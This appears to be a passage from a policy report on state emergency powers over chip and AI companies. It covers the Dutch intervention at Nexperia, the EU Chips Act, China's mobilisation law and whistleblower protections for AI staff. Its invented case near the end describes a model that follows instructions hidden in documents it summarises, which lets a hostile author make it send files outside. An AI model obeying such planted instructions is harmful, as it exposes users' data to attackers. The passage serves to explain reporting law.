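Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought a majority of Nexperia in December 2019. On 18 September 2025 the ministry received the first reports that Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, was moving money, technology and know-how to a foreign company that he controlled and largely owned. The reports also described advanced plans to close or shrink Nexperia's European factories and laboratories once enough had moved. These dates come from Karremans (2025), *Beantwoording verzoek over tijdslijn*, a timeline he sent to parliament that does not name the people who made the reports.

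The order lasted at most a year. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), it barred any change to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, operations or personnel. Yicai Global's *Nexperia Execs Seek Court Order to Shift Wingtech’s Control of Dutch Unit* reported that Wingtech said the order covered 30 entities worldwide. In practice, the minister could block or reverse decisions that might harm the company or Europe's supply of chips, while ordinary production continued, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025).

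The AP reported that the government said it had effectively seized control of Nexperia. Karremans rejected that description in the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament dated 19 November, and called the state a supervisor that could assess decisions and stop harmful ones. He is right that the order gave him no power to appoint managers or sell anything, but Nexperia lost a good deal of control over its business because it needed the minister's permission to move a machine or reorganise a department.

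The Goods Availability Act is broad enough to support an order like this. Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), the text as parliament passed it, defines goods as all things, "tangible as well as intangible", which would include patents and designs. A minister may forbid holders from altering goods, moving them or using them differently without written permission. The minister may also order changes, and the order can apply outside the Netherlands. The state must compensate holders for their losses.

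The act originally covered war, the danger of war and related circumstances. Parliament has since amended it, and ministers may now give orders to prepare for emergencies, according to Staatscourant's *Aanwijzingsbesluit toezichthoudende ambtenaren Wet beschikbaarheid goederen* (2025). This made a peacetime order possible, because the emergency only has to be one the country might face someday. The minister judges what is necessary.

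It is less clear whether the act covers personnel. Employees are not goods, as machines and patents are, so the 1952 text gives a weaker basis for a general freeze on staff changes than for a ban on shipping equipment abroad. The government could argue that know-how is an intangible good that leaves with the people who have it. The Amsterdam court that later ruled on Nexperia's management did not decide this question.

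The 1952 act also has a provision about staff that the American priority-order rules lack. Under its original text, if a company violated an order, the minister could have the violation undone at the company's expense, and its employees had to perform the services demanded of them, such as putting a relocated machine back. Anyone who deliberately refused faced up to two years in prison, though the penalties may have changed since 1952. Karremans does not appear to have used this power, and he said the order was not directed at individual employees.

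Karremans told parliament that he had considered other measures and found none that was both suitable and proportionate. The Dutch investment-screening law could not undo Wingtech's purchase, because it covers deals only as far back as September 2020. It also deals with changes of ownership, and Wingtech had owned Nexperia for almost six years.

The act would fit some parts of the AI industry rather well. A minister could forbid ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips, from moving its designs. Model weights on a Dutch company's servers are arguably intangible goods too. But the state would have less control over a model that a foreign company only offers to Dutch users, because the act depends on someone within the state's reach holding the goods.

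### The executives who went to court

The day after the order, Nexperia's chief legal officer, finance chief and head of operations asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles company disputes, to investigate the company and intervene at once. The court provisionally suspended Zhang on 2 October and confirmed the suspension on 7 October after a hearing. It also appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote and placed all but one of the company's shares under an administrator.

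According to Karremans's summary, the court's provisional concerns included self-enrichment by the chief executive, risks to the group's finances, and attempts to improperly dismiss fellow directors as well as employees, some of whom worked in European research and development. Nexperia's works council, the elected body that represents staff, joined the case as an interested party.

The court case and the minister's order were connected in practice, although the government says they are legally separate and the court agrees. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* noted in February 2026 that the order had played no role in the court's decision. In *Beantwoording vragen over de situatie omtrent de ingreep bij Nexperia* (Karremans, 2025), the minister explained that his order worked through the head office's control of its subsidiaries and therefore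 needed a cooperative board. Suspending Zhang made cooperation more likely, so the state joined the case and supported the executives' requests.

The designation probably made it safer for those executives to challenge Zhang. He had announced the dismissal of European managers, and the minister's order barred personnel changes while the court heard the executives' complaint. Ordinary employees did not have a chief legal officer's access to the court. The order also stayed secret until outsiders disclosed it on 12 October, so an engineer whose job it protected had no way of knowing that before then.

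### China's export ban and the shortage

China responded on 4 October by requiring licences for exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines, where workers cut them into chips, test them and package them. The European factories could still make wafers, but many finished chips could not leave China.

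Carmakers ran short within weeks, because a car contains hundreds of these parts and a manufacturer cannot replace one without testing the substitute. Honda stopped production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, in late October. Karremans acknowledged that some companies had halted production lines.

On 1 November the United States and China announced an arrangement to resume the exports, and companies could apply for exemptions from the Chinese ban. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. In the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), he called the suspension a constructive step after China's show of goodwill. Nexperia still had to tell him about movements of equipment and knowledge between its sites. He also said he would keep the order in reserve, because the court protected the company's interests but he was responsible for the public's.

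Laurens Dassen, leader of the pro-European party Volt, criticised the minister's judgement in a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house. He pointed out that Karremans had told The Guardian "I would do it all again" and then suspended the order less than a week later.

Karremans responded to such criticism by saying that, without the order, Europe would have lost its last production of these chips. His best argument is that China needs European wafers as much as Europe needs Chinese packaging, and if the wafer factories had also moved to China, Beijing could have cut off supplies without hurting its own plants. But nobody can check how soon the factories would have left. The court found reasons to doubt Nexperia's management, which gives him some support, though it did not find that closures were imminent.

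It is also unclear how much of the shortage the order caused. China imposed its ban four days after the order and two days after the court suspended Zhang, and it objected to both. It might still have retaliated if the executives had gone to court without the minister. Karremans knew the order was sensitive and informed China the same day, but he did not expect the ban to do so much damage, or at least never said publicly that he did. A minister who freezes a company to protect supply has to consider how a foreign government that controls the next stage of production might respond.

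### Conflicting instructions in Nijmegen and Dongguan

The dispute split the company's staff as well as its supply chain. Nexperia has more than 12,500 employees, many of them at its packaging plant in Dongguan, in southern China. After the court suspended Zhang, the head office told employees that he no longer had authority. In an open letter in October 2025, the Chinese unit told its employees they could refuse instructions from outside the unit unless its own legal representative had approved them. Under the letter, refusing would not count as a breach of discipline, even if the instructions came by company email.

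Employees in Dongguan who received orders from Nijmegen therefore had to choose between the head office and their local managers. The Chinese unit employed and paid them and could dismiss them under Chinese law. The head office owned that unit and could appeal to a Dutch court, but a Dutch judge could not protect their jobs in Dongguan, so the practical choice was to obey the local managers. The head office meanwhile dismissed a senior sales executive in China, and the Chinese unit declared that the dismissal had no effect there.

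Nexperia (2026) accuses the managers in China of disregarding lawful instructions, refusing to pay other parts of the group, opening unauthorised bank accounts and taking company seals. In China a stamped document generally binds a company, so whoever holds the seal can sign contracts in its name. The Chinese side complains that the head office cut off its wafers in late October 2025. The head office said the plant had not paid for the wafers as agreed.

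In its February ruling, the court found that a rift between Nexperia's Chinese divisions and its European and Southeast Asian divisions had severely disrupted production and put deliveries at risk. The court did not blame the staff. They had not gone on strike in either country, but the effect on customers was similar to that of a long stoppage.

Nobody has published evidence of what employees in Dongguan wanted. Some may have agreed with their managers that the Dutch state had seized a Chinese company. A worker who disagreed had strong reasons to keep quiet, since the Chinese government had taken the same side as her employer. An employee in Nijmegen who thought the court had treated Zhang unfairly would have been arguing against the acting managers, the judges and the minister.

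### Where the dispute stands

Nexperia is still divided more than a year after the order. The order could originally last until 30 September 2026 at the latest, so it has expired unless the suspension paused the time limit or the government renewed it. But the court's measures continue until the court lifts them. Two investigators are to report on Nexperia's management, and the court can then decide whether there was mismanagement and impose permanent measures.

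Both sides have turned to courts in their home countries. According to *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, Wingtech announced on 1 September 2026 that a Dongguan court had frozen about 2.14 billion yuan (roughly $330 million) of assets held by Nexperia and an affiliate, along with Nexperia's stakes in several Chinese subsidiaries. In early November Nexperia sued Wingtech and Zhang in Amsterdam for damages, which Wingtech put at $2 billion. Wingtech denies the allegations.

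On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber barred Wingtech from interfering in Nexperia's daily business and ordered it to withdraw some of its claims in China, as ANP's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* reports. Wingtech faces penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeys. It said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

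A settlement looks distant. The court-appointed managers proposed that Wingtech keep the Chinese operations and give outside investors a majority of the rest, but Wingtech refused, calling it expropriation, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*. The court says Wingtech's subsidiary still owns the shares and has only temporarily lost most of its votes.

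The Dutch state may also have to pay Wingtech, which is seeking up to $8 billion under an investment treaty between the Netherlands and China, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*. The $8 billion is an opening demand, and the tribunal would have to separate the losses caused by the minister from those caused by the court, Zhang's conduct and China's ban.

### The crisis stage of the EU Chips Act

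The European Union already had a law for chip shortages when Karremans intervened. The EU Chips Act (Regulation 2023/1781) lets the EU declare a crisis stage and then use powers it lacks in ordinary times. A crisis stage requires a serious disruption that causes significant chip shortages, and the shortages must prevent critical sectors from getting, repairing or maintaining essential products badly enough to harm society, the economy or security.

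The European Commission, the EU's executive, assesses the evidence and consults the European Semiconductor Board, which represents the member states. It can then propose a crisis stage, but only the Council, made up of national ministers, can activate it. Activation requires a qualified majority, normally at least 15 of the 27 countries representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The Council sets an end date no more than 12 months away and can extend the crisis stage.

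| Power during the crisis stage | Companies affected | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information on capacity and disruptions | Companies along the chip supply chain, usually after the Commission has asked their trade bodies | Fine of €300,000 |
| Duty to report a priority order from a non-EU government | Chip companies established in the EU | Fine of €300,000 |
| Priority orders for critical sectors | Plants with a special status under the act, companies that accepted the duty in return for public money, and some companies under a foreign priority order | 1.5% of daily turnover for each working day of non-compliance |

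The Commission can also buy chips on behalf of several member states. Smaller companies face lower penalties. For a company with annual sales of €2 billion, or about €5.5 million a day, a penalty of 1.5 percent of daily sales comes to roughly €82,000 for each working day. A profitable chipmaker might accept that penalty for a while if its commercial customers were paying enough.

European priority orders work much like the American ones and also protect companies from customers' claims for damages, but they require a Council vote and apply to only a short list of companies. A company may refuse an order that it lacks the capacity to fill or that would place an unreasonable economic burden on it.

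The Council did not activate the crisis stage during the Nexperia shortage and does not appear to have done so since. One reason may be that the act's list of critical sectors includes energy, transport, health and defence but not car manufacturing, so idle car factories alone would not clearly meet the legal test. Another reason was probably political, because the quickest remedy was an agreement with China, and formally declaring a crisis might have made one harder to reach.

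The powers would not have helped much anyway. Nexperia had taken no subsidy that required it to accept priority orders, and Germany had excluded it from one European subsidy programme. Even if the Commission could have sent it an order, the missing chips were in Dongguan and could not leave under Chinese export law. The crisis stage also does not stop an owner from moving a factory abroad, the danger Karremans gave as his reason to act.

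The crisis stage is even weaker for AI. No factory in the EU makes leading AI chips, so an order to a European plant could not produce any. TSMC's joint venture in Dresden agreed to accept priority orders in return for German subsidies, but the plant is meant for car and industrial chips. In a Taiwan crisis, the Commission could find out who held which chips and organise joint purchases, while Washington could claim chips directly from Nvidia.

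The EU is revising its Chips Act. When asked how Europe would prevent similar disruptions, the Dutch government pointed to this revision, known as Chips Act 2.0, and to support for strategic companies. To help in a case like Nexperia's, the revised crisis stage would need to cover companies that have taken no subsidies and let the Commission act on early warnings, before factories stop. It would still need some way to deal with a foreign export ban. In October 2025, stockpiles and a second packaging site outside China would have helped carmakers more than a right to have their orders filled first.

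### Strikes in a European emergency

The Chips Act doesn't give anyone the power to stop a strike. If workers walked out of a plant that had accepted a priority order, the company could tell the Commission that it lacked the capacity to deliver, and the workers would not have broken any EU rule.

Another EU law, the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2747), addresses strikes expressly. It has applied since May 2026 and lets the Council declare an emergency when a crisis disrupts trade between member states, but it leaves chips largely to the Chips Act. Under one clause, the regulation does not affect fundamental rights, including the "right or freedom to strike", or the right to negotiate collective agreements. Trade unions had pressed for this clause because the Commission's 2022 proposal would have repealed an older regulation containing the same protection. The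 final law amended that regulation instead.

The clause keeps the EU's emergency law from becoming a strike ban, but it protects strikes only in accordance with national law and practice. A government can therefore still use its own powers, and several have:

- In December 2010 Spain declared a state of alarm and put its air traffic controllers under military authority after a mass absence had closed the country's airspace.
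- In October 2022 French prefects, the state's regional representatives, ordered some striking workers back to fuel depots run by ExxonMobil and TotalEnergies. Administrative courts refused to suspend the orders.
- The Netherlands has general scarcity powers that include requisitioning labour, according to NIPV's *Bestuurlijke netwerkkaart 13 schaarste algemeen*, a guide from the Dutch public-safety institute.

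None of these cases concerned chips. The Spanish and French strikes affected travellers and drivers within days, and a government would find it harder to show the same danger from a strike at a chip plant whose customers had some chips in stock. A strike by data centre technicians who keep hospital or payment systems running would be closer to the French case.

The European Convention on Human Rights places some limits on these measures. It protects the freedom to form unions and, through it, strikes, but governments may restrict strikes when necessary for reasons such as public safety. In *Federation of Offshore Workers' Trade Unions v. Norway* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint about Norway's use of compulsory arbitration to end a strike that was shutting down its oil and gas production. The court accepted the economic consequences as a serious reason to intervene.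 A government that wanted to stop a strike at a vital chip plant would cite that decision, the closest European precedent to South Korea's threat to suspend the Samsung strike.

Britain, which has left the EU, has a stricter rule for emergencies. Under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make regulations with the force of an act of Parliament, but only if an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations can requisition or destroy property, with or without compensation, and ban travel and gatherings. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones.

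Section 23 of the act forbids ministers to use these regulations to ban "a strike or other industrial action", or any activity connected with one. Ministers could therefore requisition a data centre whose technicians were on strike and bring in other people to run it, but they could not order the technicians back to work. British governments have never used Part 2, even during the pandemic, so no court has had to decide how far the protection goes.

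The protection binds only ministers, so Parliament could still pass a law to end a particular strike. In 2023 Parliament let ministers set minimum service levels during strikes in six fields, including health and transport but not data centres. It repealed that law in December 2025. Under an older law that remains in force, workers commit a crime if they deliberately break their employment contracts knowing that this will probably endanger life, cause serious injury or expose valuable property to destruction. Prosecutors have hardly ever used this offence, but a union planning a walkout at a data centre that served hospitals would have to arrange emergency cover.

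### What Britain's data-centre status does

In September 2024 the British government classed data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water. It was the first addition to the list since 2015. The government set up a team of officials to watch for threats, promised operators priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre, and said it would coordinate the emergency services after an attack or outage.

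The status gives ministers no new legal powers. They cannot use it to reserve computing capacity for the army, ration capacity among AI developers or choose an operator's customers. Operators keep any right they had to refuse government contracts, and the status places no new limits on strikes, petitions or complaints by staff. A cyber security bill introduced in November 2025 went further by proposing binding security and incident-reporting duties for larger data centres.

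The label could affect workers indirectly. An operator that joins confidential threat briefings may ask more employees to undergo security vetting, and an employee who depends on a clearance has more to lose by speaking to a journalist. The government would also find it easier to convince a judge that a stoppage was dangerous if it had already called the site critical. But the judge would still need a legal ground for an injunction, which the label does not provide.

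Britain's legal power over such companies comes from the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers block or undo takeovers. In November 2022, three years before the Dutch order, ministers told Nexperia under the act to sell at least 86 percent of Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in Wales that it had bought the year before. The factory's staff association campaigned publicly against the decision because it feared job losses. Nexperia sold the factory to the American company Vishay in 2024.

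## China's mobilisation law and its limits on AI staff

China's National Defence Mobilisation Law goes further than the American and European powers over AI and chip companies, because it lets the state both take a company's equipment and assign citizens to work. The legislature passed the law in 2010. A revised version with 82 articles took effect on 1 October 2026, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026).

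There is no public record of a national mobilisation under either version of the law. The Chinese state has instead used ordinary regulation and informal instructions to influence which chips AI companies buy, who can acquire those companies and, reportedly, where their staff travel.

### What triggers mobilisation

Under Article 8 of the 2010 text, the state can mobilise when the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity and security are under threat. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the full parliament's annual sessions, decides on a general or partial mobilisation, and the president then issues the order. In an immediate crisis, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, can act before the Standing Committee decides, reporting to it as they do so, and no court has to approve in either case.

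The revision adds threats to "development interests" as grounds for mobilisation. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026) concludes that Beijing could now invoke the law below the threshold of war. The new phrase is vague and could plausibly cover an American chip embargo. But the change is smaller than it looks, because China's separate National Defence Law has allowed mobilisation over development interests since 2020, as the researcher Samantha Hoffman pointed out in comments carried by Onlinekhabar. Thorne (2024), in *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, testimony to a US congressional commission, already described a system for "war and non-war emergencies".

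### Taking a cloud provider's chips

The draft revision that the legislature published in April 2026 describes how officials would take AI chips from a cloud provider. The adopted law keeps a chapter on the subject, though its details may differ. Under the draft, if state reserves cannot meet the need in time after a mobilisation order, the military unit that wants the chips sends a request to a government at county level or above. That government takes the chips, registers them and gives the company a receipt. When the military has finished with them, the government must return them and pay fair compensation for direct economic losses and for anything it has lost or cannot repair.

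The draft covers equipment that a company owns or uses, so it would also apply to rented servers. It exempts household necessities and the essentials of places such as nurseries and care homes, but it does not exempt any part of a commercial data centre.

If the army took 4,000 of a provider's 10,000 chips for six months, the provider could expect compensation for servers returned broken, and perhaps for lost rental income. Its claim for a customer who left permanently for a rival would be much weaker, because that loss is less direct. The draft leaves the calculation of compensation to other state regulations. Under an American priority order, by contrast, the supplier sells the chips at its normal price.

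Several accounts stress that the revised law also allows expropriation, in which the state takes ownership of property instead of borrowing it through requisition. The Institute for the Study of War writes that expropriation has replaced requisition, but China Daily lists both, and so does the chapter title in Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026). The English text in China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) shows that the National Defence Law already provided for both, with compensation for direct losses. The distinction matters less for AI chips than for ships or buildings, because a chip that the army borrows for three years may be worth little when it comes back.

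Officials might not need to move any hardware. The draft requires suppliers of equipment, technology, data and software to put military producers first during mobilisation, much like a priority order. It also lets the state take control of telecommunications, information networks and energy supply. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are harder to claim, because the government could tell a company how to use its rented computing time in Malaysia but could not seize the servers there.

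The nearest example of requisition in practice came during the pandemic, under other laws. In February 2020 the city of Dali, in Yunnan province, requisitioned a shipment of masks bound for Chongqing. After a public outcry the city apologised and higher authorities punished officials. Local governments may therefore compete for scarce goods in a crisis, and a county with a large data centre might be tempted to keep its chips.

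### A model developer and its engineers

The requisition rules are a poor fit for model weights. The draft defines civilian resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials, whereas the Dutch law that the minister applied to Nexperia expressly covers intangible goods. The state would have a better argument under the duty to supply data and software, but that duty applies to companies that support military research, production or repairs.

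Hoffman, in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, takes the broader view that models such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, are now mobilisable assets, and that companies must prepare for military use all the time. The draft supports her claim about preparation for companies with assigned military tasks, which must keep stocks of data and software and rehearse expanding production. Its peacetime requirements for AI developers without such tasks are less clear, beyond answering official surveys of their capacity.

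The state may not need to seize a model like Kimi K3, because Moonshot has released the weights publicly and the army can copy them. The army would lack the computing power and the people to adapt the model, but the law gives the state a strong claim on both.

Under the draft, men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 must perform "national defence service" during mobilisation if the government calls on them. This means supporting military operations, dealing with war damage or helping to keep order. The government can assign people with special technical skills to this service whatever their age.

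| Draft provision | What it would mean for an AI engineer |
|---|---|
| Defence service | She must obey the officials or officers in charge and keep secrets. Her employer goes on paying her. |
| Special work rules | The authorities can change working arrangements inside companies in the mobilised area. |
| Limits on movement | The authorities can restrict where and when people travel. |
| Reservists awaiting call-up | They may not leave the place where they are registered without military approval. |

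Anyone who refuses a mobilisation duty gets a deadline from the county government, and officials compel them to comply if they miss it. Companies can also face fines, including for obstructing employees who have been called up. China's criminal code adds heavier penalties in wartime. Refusing a military requisition can bring up to three years in prison. Refusing or deliberately delaying a military procurement order can bring up to five years, or more if the consequences are serious.

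A Chinese researcher could not escape an order to retrain a model by resigning, as an American could, because defence service is a duty of citizenship rather than employment. Striking would not help either, since a worker who went on strike while on defence service would be refusing that service. The duty would not apply to foreign engineers at Chinese companies, because they are not citizens.

The draft requires the authorities to end special measures once they are unnecessary, and Datenna reports that the adopted law also requires them to be necessary, reasonable and timely. Neither version is known to set a maximum period like the 30 days in South Korea or the 80 days in the United States.

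Organisations in listed fields, including telecommunications, cybersecurity and defence research, must also train specialist teams in peacetime. AI development is not on the list, although a large cloud company probably works in at least one listed field. Datenna concludes that every Chinese company in the listed fields becomes a "defence asset" when mobilisation begins. Datenna sells software for screening Chinese companies, so it has a commercial interest in a broad reading of the law.

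### Pressure over chips without an emergency

Chinese officials have published some of their restrictions on foreign chips. On 21 May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced that operators of critical infrastructure must stop buying products from the American memory maker Micron because the products had failed a security review. On 31 July 2025 it said it had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

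Journalists have reported the stronger measures from unnamed sources:

- On 12 August 2025 Bloomberg reported that the authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government work.
- On 17 September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.
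- On 5 November 2025 Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres could use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign ones.
- In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officials had been told not to let in Nvidia's H200, and later that month that Beijing had approved a first batch for several large companies.

The government did not publicly confirm any of the four reports when they appeared. They are still credible taken together, because they come from rival news organisations and fit the published measures.

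Such informal instructions, known in China as window guidance, leave a company nothing to challenge in court. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic gave the Pentagon the same advantage. Window guidance is probably more effective, because Chinese companies depend on officials for licences, land and state contracts, and have little hope of winning in court or in the press.

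### Selling technology and companies abroad

China's controls on selling AI abroad are more formal. On 28 August 2020 the commerce and science ministries added several AI technologies, including personalised recommendation based on data analysis, to the list of technologies that need an export licence. The change came while the first Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, whose recommendation system appeared to be covered. ByteDance promised to comply with the new export rules.

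The government went further over Manus, which makes AI agents (software that carries out tasks on its own). Manus began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. Meta announced at the end of December 2025 that it was buying the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion. On 8 January 2026 the commerce ministry confirmed it would examine whether the deal complied with the rules on exports, technology transfer and overseas investment. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, announced that it had prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it.

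The announcement gave no detailed reasons, and under China's foreign investment law a security review decision is final. The order also seems to rest on the view that a company remains Chinese, for security purposes, even after its headquarters and many of its staff have left. Founders can no longer count on avoiding Chinese controls by moving to Singapore.

### Travel limits on AI researchers

On 28 February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, fearing that they might reveal confidential information or that Washington might detain an executive to gain leverage in negotiations. People could still go, according to the newspaper, but they had to report their plans in advance and describe their meetings afterwards.

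Two weeks later The Information reported that some employees of the AI developer DeepSeek could not travel abroad freely and that its parent company was holding their passports. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China during the review of the Meta deal. Officials had not publicly confirmed any of the three reports when they were published.

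If the reports are right, the legal basis differs from case to case. China's exit and entry law lets the government stop citizens from leaving if their departure might endanger national security or interests, which could cover the Manus founders. Employees in posts with access to state secrets need approval to travel. But the passport law forbids unlawfully holding another person's passport, and it is hard to see what would allow a private employer to keep employees' passports unless they had freely agreed.

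These limits keep Chinese engineers away from foreign employers, conferences and colleagues, whereas American export controls cut off some foreign engineers' access to their own company's model. The Chinese limits also weaken an engineer's position in a dispute with her employer. She can still resign with 30 days' notice, but if she cannot leave the country she can only move to another Chinese company, overseen by the same authorities. Nobody outside these companies knows how many people the limits affect, and those people have good reason not to talk to journalists.

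### Strikes without a right to strike

China's 1975 and 1978 constitutions included a freedom to strike, which the 1982 constitution dropped. No statute makes striking itself a crime, but prosecutors can charge organisers with public-order offences such as gathering a crowd to disrupt social order, and employers can dismiss strikers for absence.

Workers also cannot form an independent union, because every union must belong to the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which the Communist Party leads. During a stoppage, the trade union law requires the official union to pass on the workers' demands, but also to help the employer restore normal work. When workers at Jasic, a maker of welding equipment in Shenzhen, tried to set up their own union branch in 2018, the company dismissed several of them, and police later detained workers and students who supported them.

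Workers in China still strike. China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong group, recorded about 1,800 strikes and labour protests in 2023, mostly over unpaid wages in construction and manufacturing. The group closed in June 2025, so outsiders now know less about Chinese strikes than they did when the state began tightening its control of AI.

Technology workers have mostly protested in other ways. In March 2019 programmers started 996.ICU, an online campaign against working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, and listed companies that demanded those hours. Two years later the Supreme People's Court declared such schedules illegal. The programmers had an advantage over factory workers because they could organise on GitHub, an American site that Chinese companies also depend on.

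No large strike at a leading Chinese AI developer has come to light. Security controls are probably not the reason, because software engineers rarely went on strike even before those controls. The Chinese government would have little use for a power like South Korea's emergency adjustment, which suspends the right to strike, because Chinese workers do not have that right.

### What an employee may disclose

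Under China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, secrets can include information about the economy, science and technology. Under its counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, espionage has since July of that year also covered passing on documents or data related to "national security and interests", even if nobody has classified them. An engineer at an AI company could not easily tell whether that phrase covers a list of the company's chips, a safety test or a military customer's name.

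The uncertainty can lead to prison, as the case of the American geologist Xue Feng shows. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years for arranging the purchase of a database on China's oil industry. His defenders said that the database had been commercially available and that the authorities classified it only after the sale. In May 2023 state television reported that security officers had raided Capvision, a consultancy that connects investors with industry experts, and accused it of helping foreign clients to obtain sensitive information.

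An employee is safer taking a complaint to the authorities than to the foreign press. In 2019 the cabinet told regulators to reward and protect insiders who report serious violations, so an engineer who believed her company was faking safety tests could write to a regulator with some official encouragement. If she sent the same complaint to a foreign newspaper and a court treated it as a state secret or intelligence, she could face up to life in prison under the criminal code.

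## Reporting wrongdoing from a designated AI firm

An American engineer who discovers wrongdoing at an AI company can lawfully report it to more people than a Chinese engineer can. She loses some of those options if the government classifies what she found. Designation alone does not classify any information, but it can bring a company closer to classified government work.

### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, an engineer with a security clearance at a California laboratory tests an AI model that the Pentagon already uses. She finds that the model sometimes follows instructions hidden in documents it summarises, so a hostile author could make it send files to an outside address. Her manager tells the Pentagon that the flaw is minor, and the model stays in service. Three weeks later the Pentagon classifies the test result.

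| Whom she could tell | Before classification | After classification |
|---|---|---|
| Her employer | Her manager, or anyone at the company who can investigate | Only colleagues with the right clearance and a need to know |
| California's attorney general | Yes, though the law protects only some staff and some risks | Not the result itself |
| An inspector general | Yes | Yes, through a secure channel |
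| Congress | Any member or committee | Members and cleared staff with a need to know, through a secure channel |
| A court | She can sue over retaliation or fraud | She can still sue, but the government may withhold the evidence |
| The press | She may lose her job, and prosecution is unlikely | She risks prison |

The table shows only whom she may tell. Other laws govern whether she can be fired for reporting, and they do not fully protect her even when she is entitled to make the report.

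### What makes a test result secret

Under a 2009 executive order, information can be classified only if an official with the authority to classify decides that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The information must also belong to the government, be under its control, or come from work done by or for it. The Pentagon could therefore classify a test that the laboratory ran under a defence contract. It would have a much weaker claim to classify a test that the laboratory ran for itself on the version it sells to the public, even if that test revealed the same flaw.

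Nuclear weapons design is the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act treats such information as secret from the moment someone creates it, although lawyers dispute whether the rule can bind private citizens who work out the information on their own. If an engineer's test makes a model describe a working bomb, the engineer may hold secret information before any official has looked at it.

A priority order does not make anything secret, and staff can still discuss their work as far as their contracts allow. Under an export control, the engineer can still describe a failed test to an American official. The "covered frontier model" label comes closer to imposing secrecy because it depends on a classified benchmark, and her model's score would probably be classified too.

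The 2009 order also forbids officials to classify information to hide a crime or a mistake, or to avoid embarrassment. If the engineer thinks that happened here, she can formally challenge the classification. The agency is supposed to answer within 60 days, and after 120 days without a reply she can appeal to an interagency panel. A model with a serious flaw could stay in service for months while she waits.

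### California's law covers few people and few risks

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main state law written for staff at frontier AI companies. It bars those companies from forbidding certain employees to report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can act, and from punishing them if they do. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

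The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The engineer in the example probably qualifies because she tests models for safety. A colleague in sales who overheard the manager's call to the Pentagon probably does not. However, an older California law protects employees generally when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law.

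To be protected under SB 53, a safety warning must also concern a catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that a lower threshold better suits the uncertain risks of frontier models. Stolen military files could lead to deaths, but the engineer would have to show reasonable cause to expect harm on that scale. The act also excludes risks that arise from lawful activity of the federal government, so the company could argue that this exclusion covers whatever happens once the Pentagon uses the model.

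She has another argument if the company violated SB 53, for example by making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. This argument would not depend on how many people the flaw might hurt.

Once the result is classified, she cannot give it to the attorney general, because a state law cannot authorise anyone to disclose federal secrets. SB 53 may still help her, since it also protects reports to a federal authority. If the company fired her for going to a federal inspector general, she could argue that SB 53 covered the report, but she could not prove her case without discussing the secret.

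### The federal bill for AI staff

No federal law protects AI employees as such. A bill called the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would, and Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with Democratic and Republican co-sponsors. It would bar employers from punishing current or former staff and independent contractors who report one of two things:

- An "AI violation", which means a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security.
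- An "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI.

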